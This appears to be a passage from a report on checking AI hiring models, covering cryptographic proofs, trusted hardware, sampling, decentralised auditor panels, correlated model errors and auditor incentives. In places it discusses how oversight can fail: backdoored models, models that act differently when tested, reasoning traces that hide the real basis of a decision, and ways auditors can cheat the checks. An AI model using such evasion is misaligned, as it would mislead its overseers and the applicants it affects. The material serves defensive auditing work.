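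Bisection could therefore punish an honest party. Two correct runs on different chips would differ early on, and the referee would trace the dispute to a rounding difference. Verde avoids this by fixing the order of operations so that every chip gets identical results. *TAO* (2025) instead lets each chip work in its usual way and accepts results within a range set for each type of operation. A dispute ends at a single operation, which the referee judges against theoretical error limits or gives to a committee to re-run. Fixing the order slows computation, whereas a tolerance has to be wide enough to cover normal differences between chips, which lets a cheat alter results within the same range.

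Re-execution adds little computation when nobody challenges a result, but it catches false results only if somebody is able and willing to repeat the run. The hiring vendor will not want to give its weights to strangers, and data-protection law may forbid sharing applicants' files with them, so the challenger would probably be an auditor under contract. If that auditor never repeats a run, false results become final.

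### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider check a score without having the weights or repeating the run. The vendor first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, since proof systems need exact equations, and publishes a commitment to the converted weights. When the model scores an applicant, the vendor's software records every intermediate value and produces a proof that all of them satisfy the model's equations. The employer then checks the score and the proof against the commitment and the applicant's file.

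Checking a computation can take less work than repeating it, as an older technique called Freivalds' algorithm shows. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications. Suppose the vendor claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C, each a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. This takes only three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, because the vendor could not predict the random column. Modern proof systems extend such random checks to a whole model, and commitments let the checker run them without seeing the weights.

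The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that zkLLM, a 2024 system, could prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) still reported timings only for selected components of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Proofs on ordinary processors remain slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured almost nine minutes for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion weights, reading just 16 tokens (words or pieces of words).

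Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Solberg proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip and cost about 6.4 cents. Anthropic's FlashProve handles the largest model so far, Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses 16 billion of them for each token. It proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip.

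Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover, and Song reports that FlashProve takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to read the same text. This is too slow to prove every answer of a busy chatbot, but it is practical for a few thousand job applications.

The conversion to whole numbers changes the model's behaviour. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, and its MMLU score is 81.8% instead of 83.2%. If an auditor tests the original and the vendor proves runs of the converted version, the proofs will be valid but will concern a model that nobody audited. The vendor has to submit the converted model for the audit and then serve that same version.

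Buyers should also ask what a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and it would not detect that the provider had cut the reply short. Solberg's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops, but they are not zero-knowledge. Each discloses a little about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model. A hiring vendor that uses an open model could accept this, but one with a secret model would need a system like FlashProve, which hides the weights. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but it tested the programs that carry out the protocol without proving them correct.

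Auditors can also use zero-knowledge proofs to answer questions about a hidden model or its data. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a 2024 system in which the developer first commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the data or the model, with a proof that the result is correct. The hiring vendor's auditor could find out what share of past applicants in the training data were women, or how often the model's score changes when only the applicant's name changes, without seeing any files.

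Training is much harder to prove than a single run of a model because it is longer and partly random. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token challenge takes 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, one machine would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion training tokens. Proofs of training for large language models can therefore only be spot checks.

### Protected hardware

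A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a far cheaper way to show which model ran. Even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change what happens inside this isolated part of the processor. An employer could use one through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The vendor loads its scoring program and the encrypted weights into the TEE.
2. The hardware hashes the program, and the program hashes the weights.
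3. The chip signs these hashes with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The employer's software checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the audit report.
5. If they match, it sends the applicant's file over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, and receives a signed score.

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead on a model with 8 billion weights. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server's output in tokens per second fell by less than 3%, but users waited about 16% longer for the first token. Allen and colleagues cite overheads close to zero for a model with 70 billion weights.

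A TEE can also resolve a conflict over secrecy. The vendor wants to keep its weights from the auditor, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions from the vendor, which could train its model to pass them. Both can send their files encrypted to a TEE that runs the test and discloses only the result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues proposed this in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and built a prototype that ran standard tests on a Llama 3.1 model. Users can later check that the model serving them is the one that was tested. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined also presented methods for audits in which neither side shows the other its files. Developers also have their own reasons to use TEEs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using them to protect model weights and customers'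 data.

The guarantee depends on the hardware, and in 2025 researchers published physical attacks that broke attestation on widely used server chips. Allen and colleagues discuss one of them, TEE.Fail, in which an attacker with hands-on access to the server places a device on the connection between the processor and its memory. To protect very large memories at high speed, the chips always encrypt identical data at the same location in the same way, which leaks information. An attacker who uses this leak to extract the signing keys can forge an attestation for a program that never ran. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers with physical access, and Intel's documentation had already described the trade-off in the encryption.

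That reply may satisfy a bank that rents a server in a guarded data centre and worries about hackers, but it is much less reassuring in an audit, where the company under suspicion may own the server. The hiring vendor should therefore run its model in a data centre that somebody else controls, although the employer then has to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker. Allen and colleagues report recent work on attestations that also identify the machine and show that it is in a secured data centre.

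Other weaknesses don't require physical access. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak let attackers forge attestations using software alone. A manufacturer could also secretly help a spy agency produce valid attestations for a fake TEE, and the design would not reveal it. Somebody also has to read the code behind the hash, because an attested program could forward each application to a different model elsewhere. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current TEEs as unsuitable for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, but a hiring model should usually fit.

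### Checking a random sample

An auditor who can't afford to check every score can check a random sample. Suppose 1% of a large set of scores came from a substituted model, and each check reliably identifies such a score. The chance that 300 checks all find nothing is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. At Solberg's speed and price, 300 proofs of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $19 and take one chip less than eight hours, whereas a million would cost $64,000.

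Rarer substitution is harder to catch. If the vendor substitutes 0.1% of the scores, 300 checks have only a 26% chance of finding a substituted score, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks to bring that chance back to 95%. A vendor that used its substitute model for only a few applicants would probably go undetected.

The checks also have to be accurate. If each one misses half of the substitutes, the chance of catching any at the 1% rate falls from 95% to 78%. False alarms can be just as damaging. If a check wrongly flags 1% of genuine scores, an honest vendor has a 95% chance of being flagged at least once in 300 checks. Cryptographic proofs produce practically no false alarms, but statistical comparisons of answers do, so an auditor who uses such comparisons should look at the number of alarms before accusing anyone.

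The vendor should commit to all its scores before anyone draws the sample, so that it doesn't know in advance which ones the auditor will check. If the sample depends only on the hash of the vendor's log, the vendor can keep changing a trivial detail to get a new hash until the sample avoids the substituted scores. With a 5% chance of success each time, it would need about 20 attempts. The sample should therefore also depend on a random number that an independent source publishes after the vendor has committed.

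Song applies sampling within a single response. The provider runs its model in the usual number format, without converting to whole numbers, and later proves randomly chosen parts of the computation. The design takes 315 samples per response, enough to defeat even a provider that makes an enormous number of attempts. But at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would take 2,073 samples. Song argues, however, that the usual ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of the computation.

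*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation. The provider commits to every intermediate value in a run, and the checker follows a random path from the output back to the input, examining only the values and weights along it. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Allen and colleagues consider the check strong evidence against a provider that simply runs a different model, because its intermediate values would differ throughout. Security against a provider that invents the intermediate values is still an open problem.

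### What a valid proof leaves open

When these methods work, they establish that a particular program, with particular weights, produced a particular output from a particular input, but not that the test was a good one. The vendor could prove that the audited model scored 2,000 invented applicants and shortlisted men and women at the same rate. If none of those applicants had a career break, the test would miss a model that penalises mothers for taking one, even though every proof was valid. Proofs are also subject to the oracle problem, since a correct calculation on false data gives a false result, and they cannot rule out that a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

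Even an auditor who has the weights may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted during training. Allen and colleagues point out that there is no generally effective way to find one. If the auditor passes a model with a backdoor, a proof would show only that customers are using that same model.

This is still very useful when something goes wrong. If rejected applicants later find evidence of discrimination, the vendor cannot blame an old version or a temporary server, and the auditor cannot claim to have tested something else.

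### Which methods need a blockchain

Optimistic execution gains the most from a blockchain, because it needs a referee to hold deposits, enforce deadlines and rule on the last step of a dispute. A smart contract can do this for parties that would not agree on a human referee. But for large AI models, the last step may be too big for a contract to handle, and an audit firm or an arbitrator could do the same job under an ordinary agreement.

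Anyone with a suitable computer can check a zero-knowledge proof or a TEE's signature without a blockchain. Checking one of Solberg's proofs takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and each proof is about 135 megabytes, far too large to store on a blockchain. Having a smart contract check a small proof makes sense when payment should be automatic, for example when an employer pays only for scores from the audited model. The commitment to the weights needs a public record that the vendor can't alter, and a witnessed log would be enough. A blockchain can supply the random numbers for sampling, but so can a public service run by NIST, the US standards agency.

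Good proofs remove part of a decentralised audit network's work. One computer can establish whether a proof is valid, so having five auditors vote on it adds nothing. The network would still have to choose the tests and decide whether the results are acceptable.

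## How a distributed panel of auditors reaches a verdict

Hashes and proofs can establish which model ran and what it produced, but not whether its reasoning was good. TRUST, the design that audits written reasoning, has a panel of auditors vote on that. Its two papers give a voting rule, assumed error rates and formulas, so anyone can recompute how often the panel would be right under those assumptions.

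### Splitting the reasoning into steps

TRUST first turns a trace into a diagram. A language model sorts the text into five levels: the goal, the strategy, the tactics, the individual steps, and single operations such as a multiplication. It cuts each level into pieces, rates their difficulty, records which pieces depend on which, and assigns each one to a type of auditor. If a piece later fails, everything that depends on it fails too, so auditors don't have to check conclusions that rest on a known mistake.

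Huang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a school maths problem. A company builds a third of a tunnel at its usual speed. New equipment then makes it 20% faster, but the crew works only 80% of its former hours, and the whole tunnel takes 185 days. The task is to find how long it would have taken without the equipment. The strategy is to multiply speed by hours, which gives a daily output of 96% of the old level (1.2 × 0.8). The operations are calculations such as two-thirds divided by 0.96, and the answer is 180 days. A program can check the calculations, but not whether "speed" means progress per hour. If it meant progress per day, the answer would be about 208 days, even though the calculations leading to 180 would still be correct.

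A single language model splits the trace into pieces before any auditor sees it, so the network still has a single point of failure. If the model drops a sentence or misses a dependency, the auditors cannot recover it by voting. Huang and colleagues also concede that an error spread over several pieces may go undetected when each piece looks valid alone. For example, the hiring model might credit an applicant twice for the same course, once as education and once as training.

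The 2026 version describes three tiers of auditor:

| Auditor | Typical work | Share of checks | Assumed error rate | Cost per check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | Arithmetic, code, data formats | 60–70% | 0% | $0.001–0.01 | under 0.1 seconds |
| Language models | Ordinary logical steps | 25–35% | about 5% | $0.01–0.10 | 1–5 seconds |
| Human experts | Strategy, safety, hard or ambiguous steps | 5–10% | about 30% | $1–10 | minutes to hours |

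Huang and colleagues attribute the experts' high error rate to variability and fatigue. Presumably it also matters that the experts get the hardest questions.

These shares suit mathematics better than hiring, where much of the reasoning is judgement. If each applicant's trace contained four steps that needed human review, and five experts checked each step, checking one trace would cost $20 to $200. Auditing all 2,000 applicants would cost $40,000 to $400,000, so the network would have to check only a sample.

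### Drawing the panel and collecting votes

For each step, a smart contract draws a panel from the available auditors of the right type. It uses a verifiable random function, which produces a random number and a proof that nobody rigged it. An auditor's chance of selection is proportional to its stake, so an auditor that has deposited 50 tokens is five times as likely to get a given seat as one that has deposited 10.

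The auditors vote by commit-reveal. Each one decides whether the step passes or fails, and posts only a salted hash of the vote. After the commitment deadline, the auditors reveal their votes and salts, and the contract checks them against the hashes. An auditor who commits but never reveals loses the stake for that round, which discourages auditors from withholding a vote after seeing how others voted.

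This prevents auditors from copying votes from the blockchain, but they can still compare notes in a private chat. Even auditors who have never met can paste the same step into the same chatbot.

A step passes if the auditors who vote for it hold at least 66% of the panel's stake. When all stakes are equal, a panel of five needs four votes, because three votes are only 60%. But if one auditor holds 40% of the stake and the other four hold 15% each, the large holder can block any step alone and needs only two others to pass one. Stake affects both who is drawn for the panel and how much each vote counts, but Huang and colleagues treat all seats as equal in their calculations.

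### The odds for a single step

The paper's example is a panel of five human experts. An honest expert errs 30% of the time, and each seat has a 10% chance of going to an adversary who always votes wrongly. How likely is this panel to pass a sound step?

The 2026 paper prints a probability of 0.847, but its formula gives 0.391:

- A seat votes correctly if its holder is honest and right, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.
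- All five seats vote correctly with a probability of 0.63⁵ = 0.099.
- Exactly four do so with a probability of 5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 = 0.291.
- The chance of at least four correct votes is the sum, about 0.391 before rounding.

The panel would therefore reject about 61% of sound steps, four times as many as the printed figure implies.

A flawed step passes if at least four of the five auditors wrongly approve it. Each auditor does so with a probability of 0.37, so the chance of a wrong pass is 5 × 0.37⁴ × 0.63 + 0.37⁵, or about 6.6%. The two error rates differ so much because more than half the time neither side gets four votes, and a step without four votes in favour fails by default.

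Such caution makes a rejection almost uninformative. The 2025 paper estimates that 70% to 85% of the steps in typical traces are correct. If 800 of 1,000 steps are sound, the panel rejects about 487 of the sound steps and 187 of the 200 flawed ones, so 72% of its rejections are mistakes. Its approvals are much more reliable, since only about 4% go to flawed steps.

Adding experts would not fix this, even if their errors were independent. Each expert is right 63% of the time, which is below the 66% threshold, so a larger panel is more likely to miss the threshold. With 101 experts, a sound step would pass only about 28% of the time. A panel of five deciding by simple majority would pass 73% of sound steps, but also 27% of flawed ones.

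The papers also claim that the design withstands 30% malicious participants. At that level, each expert seat has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 probability of being right. A five-seat panel then does slightly worse than chance, passing 18% of sound steps and 20% of flawed ones.

### From steps to a whole trace

To judge a whole trace, TRUST gives each step a weight and adds up the weights of the steps that passed. The trace passes if that sum is a large enough share of the total weight. Huang and colleagues recommend a threshold between 55% and 75%.

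The main theorem limits the chance that a valid trace fails. It requires the average pass rate to exceed the threshold by a safe margin, which a mathematical trace easily does. If programs check 60% of the steps, language models 30% and experts 10%, the average pass rate is about 93% even with the corrected figure for experts. This mix also explains how the claim about malicious participants can hold for a whole trace, because the model assumes that programs and language models are never malicious, and they check at least nine-tenths of the steps. When experts check every step, the average falls to 39% and the theorem no longer applies. A valid trace of 20 such steps would have about an 11% chance of passing at the 55% threshold.

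The theorem does not limit the chance that a flawed trace passes, which is the error an employer relying on the audit would worry about most. The 2025 paper addresses this error in a chart, which shows overall accuracy above 99.99% for a range of thresholds under the assumed error rates. The paper also estimates that many auditors approving everything without looking could nearly double the rate at which incorrect steps pass. The effect could be larger, since five honest experts pass a flawed step 3.1% of the time, and replacing one with an auditor who approves everything raises this to 8.4%.

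Adding up weights is also a poor way to catch a single fatal error. Suppose a trace has 20 equally weighted steps and the panel correctly rejects the one flawed step. The other 19 carry 95% of the weight, so the trace still passes. The 2026 version prevents this by also requiring every step on the critical path, the chain of logic from the question to the answer, to pass. But if three of those steps need human experts, a sound trace has only a 6% chance of passing (0.391³). The theorem covers the weighted total but not this stricter rule.

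TRUST can also send a failed step back to the model with a critique and audit the new version, for up to five rounds. This may well improve the reasoning, but it also gives a bad step more chances to pass. If the model keeps producing flawed versions and each has a 6.6% chance of passing, there is a 29% chance that at least one of five will pass. The trace that finally passes is also not the one behind the original decision, so auditing it would not help an applicant who had already lost a job because of the first version.

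### What the experiments measured

Huang and colleagues tested the design on 200 reasoning traces whose individual steps were already labeled. TRUST scored 72.4%, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of language models and 67.7% for the best single model. With so few traces, the 3.7-point lead over the majority vote may well be due to chance.

Huang and colleagues then simulated dishonest auditors by flipping some of the votes. With 20% of votes flipped, TRUST scored 63.4% and the majority vote 61.4%. They write that TRUST's advantage grows with corruption, but in their results it shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0. TRUST's score with 20% of votes flipped also varied by 3.8 points between runs, which is more than its lead over the majority vote.

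The test also casts doubt on the assumed 5% error rate for language models, at which a panel of five would pass 98% of sound steps. The best single model in the experiment was wrong about 32% of the time. If that rate applied to individual steps, the panel would pass only 48% of sound steps.

Another experiment tested whether auditors favour their own work. Two models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and GPT-OSS-20B, wrote traces for 200 questions, and various auditors judged them. GPT-OSS-20B approved its own traces 44 percentage points more often than the other model's. It was still the most accurate auditor, at 60.9%, while TRUST scored 34.1% and the best ordinary vote 30.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that TRUST removes bias while improving accuracy over other panels. However, they define bias as approving one's own work more often than others', and a panel has no work of its own, so the results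 table has no bias score for TRUST. Its accuracy is also very low, since tossing a coin would have scored about 50% if the verdicts were simply pass or fail.

TRUST's most impressive result comes from its smallest test, in which 15 doctoral students in computer science worked alongside language models and programs to audit reasoning about 10 school mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. TRUST scored 0.89, people auditing without it scored 0.77, and single language models scored between 0.30 and 0.50. The 2026 version of the paper mentions 30 participants but reports the same scores.

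The same test included versions of TRUST that cut the traces at random or into pieces of fixed length. These all scored 0.40, lower than most of the single models. This suggests that the gain comes from dividing the reasoning sensibly and matching the pieces to suitable auditors, although the simpler versions may have differed in other ways.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of decentralisation, because Huang and colleagues did not give the same pieces to auditors working for a single organisation and compare the results. An audit firm could adopt the diagram, the routing and the mixed panel, using its own staff as the experts. Decentralisation would therefore need some other justification, such as making the panel harder to bribe.

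### When auditors make the same mistakes

All the panel calculations so far multiply the auditors' error rates together, which is valid only if their errors are independent. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that language models may make similar mistakes. They suggest recruiting auditors from different model families and adding correlation to the formulas, but their guarantees do not account for it.

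Adding auditors helps much less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of approving a flawed step, and a simple majority decides. If errors are independent, five auditors approve 16% of flawed steps and 21 auditors approve only 2.6%. Now suppose that 20% of flawed steps contain a mistake that fools every auditor, and that on the rest each auditor errs independently 12.5% of the time. Each auditor's overall error rate is still 30%, but a panel of five now approves 21% of flawed steps, and a panel of 21 or even a thousand approves 20%.

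Language models' errors appear to be far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would predict.

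Kohli converts such results into a number of effective votes, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 give 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, five judges give just under two, and a panel of any size gives at most about 2.6. The full panel scored 72.0%, barely above its best member at 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

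Part of the shortfall could reflect ambiguous questions on which the human majority is no better than the models. But Kohli found that question difficulty accounted for less than a seventh of the shortfall on the main test.

Researchers have measured the problem directly in hiring, among other areas. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared a quarter of the ratings with human ones. Models from different companies tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction, typically with a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants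 may have been poor candidates for any employer, so shared error may not explain the whole difference. Still, a language model auditing the hiring vendor's reasoning is likely to apply some of the same standards for a good résumé.

In multiple-choice tests of up to 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They also found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

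Some problems are too hard for every available auditor. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17 (5.2%). No vote among these models could therefore score above 94.8%. A network would have trouble estimating the share of problems that all its auditors fail from how often pairs of them err together, because Chen's best estimate from such data was only 2.3%.

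Voting can also discard knowledge that some panel members have. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted.

Recruiting from different families helps less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. The rate depends on each model's error rate, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

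*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two auditors that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors were independent, and 3.7% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. When the researchers judged claims by reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another reading method. A network would do better to choose auditors for accuracy first and variety of model family second. Variety still has some value, since Chen found that a mixed group of models beat repeated answers from one model of equal quality.

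Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that an audit network could run with little effort. The network presents each auditor with a claim and its opposite, such as "this applicant meets the experience requirement" and "this applicant does not meet it". An auditor who accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which. If two auditors accept both, they have made the same error. The check misses auditors who consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which accounts for most of the mistakes careful auditors make.

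People's errors overlap less than those of language models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three well-known models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, five models with that correlation are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes, and five people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8. Human experts are therefore a better choice for extra seats on the panel, although in TRUST they cost about 100 times as much per check. This advantage disappears if they secretly use a language model to do the work, which would be hard to prevent in an anonymous network.

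### Whether a written trace is adequate evidence

Even a perfect panel could judge only what the model wrote. Suppose the hiring model marks an applicant down because she has a woman's name, and then writes that she has little leadership experience. If her résumé does show little leadership experience, every statement in the trace is true and every step follows, so five competent experts should pass it. Huang and colleagues mention that traces can misrepresent a model's reasoning, but a panel voting on the text cannot detect this.

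The proofs of inference described in the previous section would not detect it either. They can show that the audited model produced both the trace and the score, which stops the vendor from having another program write a tidier explanation afterwards, but they can't show that the stated reasons led to the score. A better test is to submit the same application under a man's name. If the score rises and the new trace still doesn't mention the name, the auditor knows that the written reasons are incomplete.

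Traces could also become less informative as models change. If a model could control what its reasoning shows, a vendor could use this to keep awkward reasons out of the text. If a model writes only a sentence or two before it ranks an applicant, TRUST has little to split up for the auditors to check.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examines the wider problem of how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. According to the institute's introduction, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the report draws on 25 expert interviews.

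Auditors should still read the traces they can get. A trace that shows the system explicitly penalising a career break is strong evidence against the vendor, and a panel may find one much sooner than it could get a result from a statistical test. A clean trace is much weaker evidence for the vendor, so before accepting a pass from the panel, an employer should also ask for the shortlist rates for men and women and the results of tests that changed only the name.

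## Paying and penalising auditors, and who can capture the vote

A panel catches a flaw only if its members look for it. An audit firm can supervise its staff and dismiss the careless ones, but an open network has to rely mostly on the payments and penalties in its smart contract. Those must make careful, honest work the most profitable choice for auditors.

### Why networks reward agreement

Auditors are needed because a smart contract cannot determine, for example, whether a hiring model treated a career break unfairly. This also means the contract cannot base their pay on whether their answers are right. Many designs therefore treat the majority's answer as the right one, paying auditors who voted with it and penalising those who voted against it.

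The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place. Many chose Grand Central Station. Such an obvious choice is called a Schelling point. In a vote on a fact, the truth can be the Schelling point, in which case each voter expects the others to tell it and does best by telling it too.

This can go wrong when one auditor notices more than the others. TRUST pays 6 units for a vote that agrees with the consensus. A vote that disagrees earns nothing and has up to a 50% chance of losing the auditor 8 units. At that maximum, dissent costs 4 units on average. Suppose an auditor of the hiring model realises that postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the rest of the panel will notice. Voting to fail the step would lose her 2 units on average (0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 4), while voting to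 pass it would earn her 4.

Peer prediction, a family of payment rules from economics and computer science, also compares auditors with each other but is designed not to reward mere conformity. In a simple version, the network pays two auditors based on how much more often they agree on the same step than on unrelated steps. An auditor who approves everything agrees with a colleague equally often in both cases, so earns nothing.

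This rule's weakness is that it rewards shared mistakes as well as shared knowledge. If 80% of steps are sound and two auditors independently judge 70% of steps correctly, they agree on 58% of shared steps and about 53% of unrelated ones. They earn about 5% of the maximum payment for this careful work. If both instead paste every step into the same chatbot, and it approves steps at the same rate they did, they always agree on shared steps and earn about nine times as much.

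### The verifier's dilemma

Payment also has to cover the cost of checking. Where a result stands unless somebody challenges it, challengers earn money only by catching false results, which creates the verifier's dilemma. If they check everything, the vendor has no reason to cheat, so challengers find nothing and earn nothing. They then stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again.

Suppose a check costs $10 and catching a false result pays $1,000. Checking is profitable only if more than 1% of results are false, so challengers who work for profit have no reason to check a vendor that cheats less often. A reward of $10,000 would lower that threshold to 0.1%, but no reward can lower it to zero.

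A network can instead pay people for checking, even if they find nothing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) design such payments in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* for prediction markets, where people bet on events and somebody must decide afterwards what happened. Their system offers a reward for voting on each disputed question, and the vote goes ahead only if voters commit enough stake. In simulations based on past disputes, 99% of the questions that met this condition needed a total reward of no more than about $120 when checking had its baseline cost, and less than $500 when it was expensive.

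An audit of a hiring model would need much larger rewards, because it can take specialists days or weeks. Paying for votes also doesn't show that the voters did the work.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a dishonest vote gains an auditor *G*, the network has a probability *p* of detecting it, and detection costs the auditor both the gain and a deposit *S*. Cheating then yields (1 − *p*)*G* − *pS* on average. It loses money only if

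*S* > *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

For a gain of $1 million and a 10% chance of detection, the deposit must exceed $9 million. At a 50% chance it must exceed $1 million, and at 1% it must exceed $99 million. If the auditor can keep the bribe after losing the deposit, the condition becomes *S* > *G* / *p*, so at a 10% chance the deposit must exceed $10 million.

Few auditors would deposit such sums to earn the $1 to $10 that a human check costs in TRUST. If the vendor splits $1 million equally among four auditors on a panel of five, each needs a deposit of more than $2.25 million. At 5% interest, tying up that money costs $112,500 a year. An auditor paid $10 a check would need to do 11,250 checks a year to cover this cost.

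Raising the chance of detection is more practical. In Liu and colleagues' design, anyone who thinks a vote was wrong can post a bond to send the vote to a more trusted reviewer. If the reviewer catches every wrong vote, the stake needed to control a vote only has to match the possible gain.

Detecting a corrupt judgement is harder, because a bribed vote can look like an honest mistake. TRUST assumes that its human experts err 30% of the time, so one wrong vote is very weak evidence of dishonesty. A network that penalises only proven dishonesty may have a tiny chance of catching a bribed auditor, but one that penalises every wrong vote will regularly take money from honest auditors, who will want higher fees to compensate.

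### Approving everything without looking

Huang and colleagues calculate that an honest expert who errs 30% of the time earns 3.0 units per step at the highest slashing probability (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4). An auditor who approves every step without checking can earn more. If *b* is the share of sound steps, this auditor earns an average of 6*b* − 4(1 − *b*), or 10*b* − 4, units per step. This comes to 4.0 units when 80% of steps are sound. At 70%, the bottom of Huang and colleagues' range, the auditor still earns 3.0 units, the same as the honest expert.

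Huang and colleagues recognise the problem but expect auditors who approve everything to profit only until their reputation collapses. Under their own rule it would not collapse, because reputation is a running average of how often an auditor agreed with the consensus. It would settle around 0.8 for the auditor who approves everything and 0.7 for the honest expert.

They also propose planting steps with known errors. If a share *h* of all steps are planted errors, an auditor who approves everything earns 4 − 8*h*, which drops below the honest expert's 3.0 once *h* exceeds 12.5%. At that rate, the network pays for eight checks to get seven real ones. If careful work also requires effort worth 1 unit per step from the honest expert, *h* has to exceed 25%.

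A heavier penalty for missing planted errors would let the network plant fewer of them. With 2% planted, a penalty of about 64 units per miss would remove the advantage of not looking. Honest experts would also pay it for the 30% of planted errors they miss, which would lower their average earnings to 2.6 units per step.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or auditors will learn to spot them. Huang and colleagues suggest a mixture of obvious contradictions, subtle slips and specialist errors such as a misapplied law. Honest auditors should approve fewer steps as the difficulty rises, while those who aren't looking will approve nearly all. This is a good test of attention, but somebody has to know the right answers in advance, so it can't measure whether auditors would recognise a kind of discrimination that the network's designers have never thought of.

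These earnings hold only if the consensus is always correct. But TRUST's example panel of five experts rejects about 61% of sound steps. If pay depends on that panel's verdicts and 80% of steps are sound, an auditor would earn the most by rejecting everything: about 4.7 units per step, compared with 2.4 for honest checking and 0.5 for approving everything. The network would therefore need to plant sound steps as well as flawed ones.

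### When attackers become the consensus

Huang and colleagues conclude in their main economic result, the Safety-Profitability Theorem, that honest auditors make money and malicious ones lose it. In their example, a malicious auditor loses 4.0 units per step, and the chance of at least breaking even over a day of 1,440 steps is below 1 in 10²⁷. They first set the slashing probability at 0.2, below the theorem's required minimum of 0.33. The 2026 version of the paper raises it to 0.35.

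A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes malicious auditors always vote wrongly and disagree with the consensus. If they control the verdict, their votes are the consensus, and each of them earns 6 units for every wrong vote. An honest expert agrees with them only by mistake and loses 1.0 unit per step on average (0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4).

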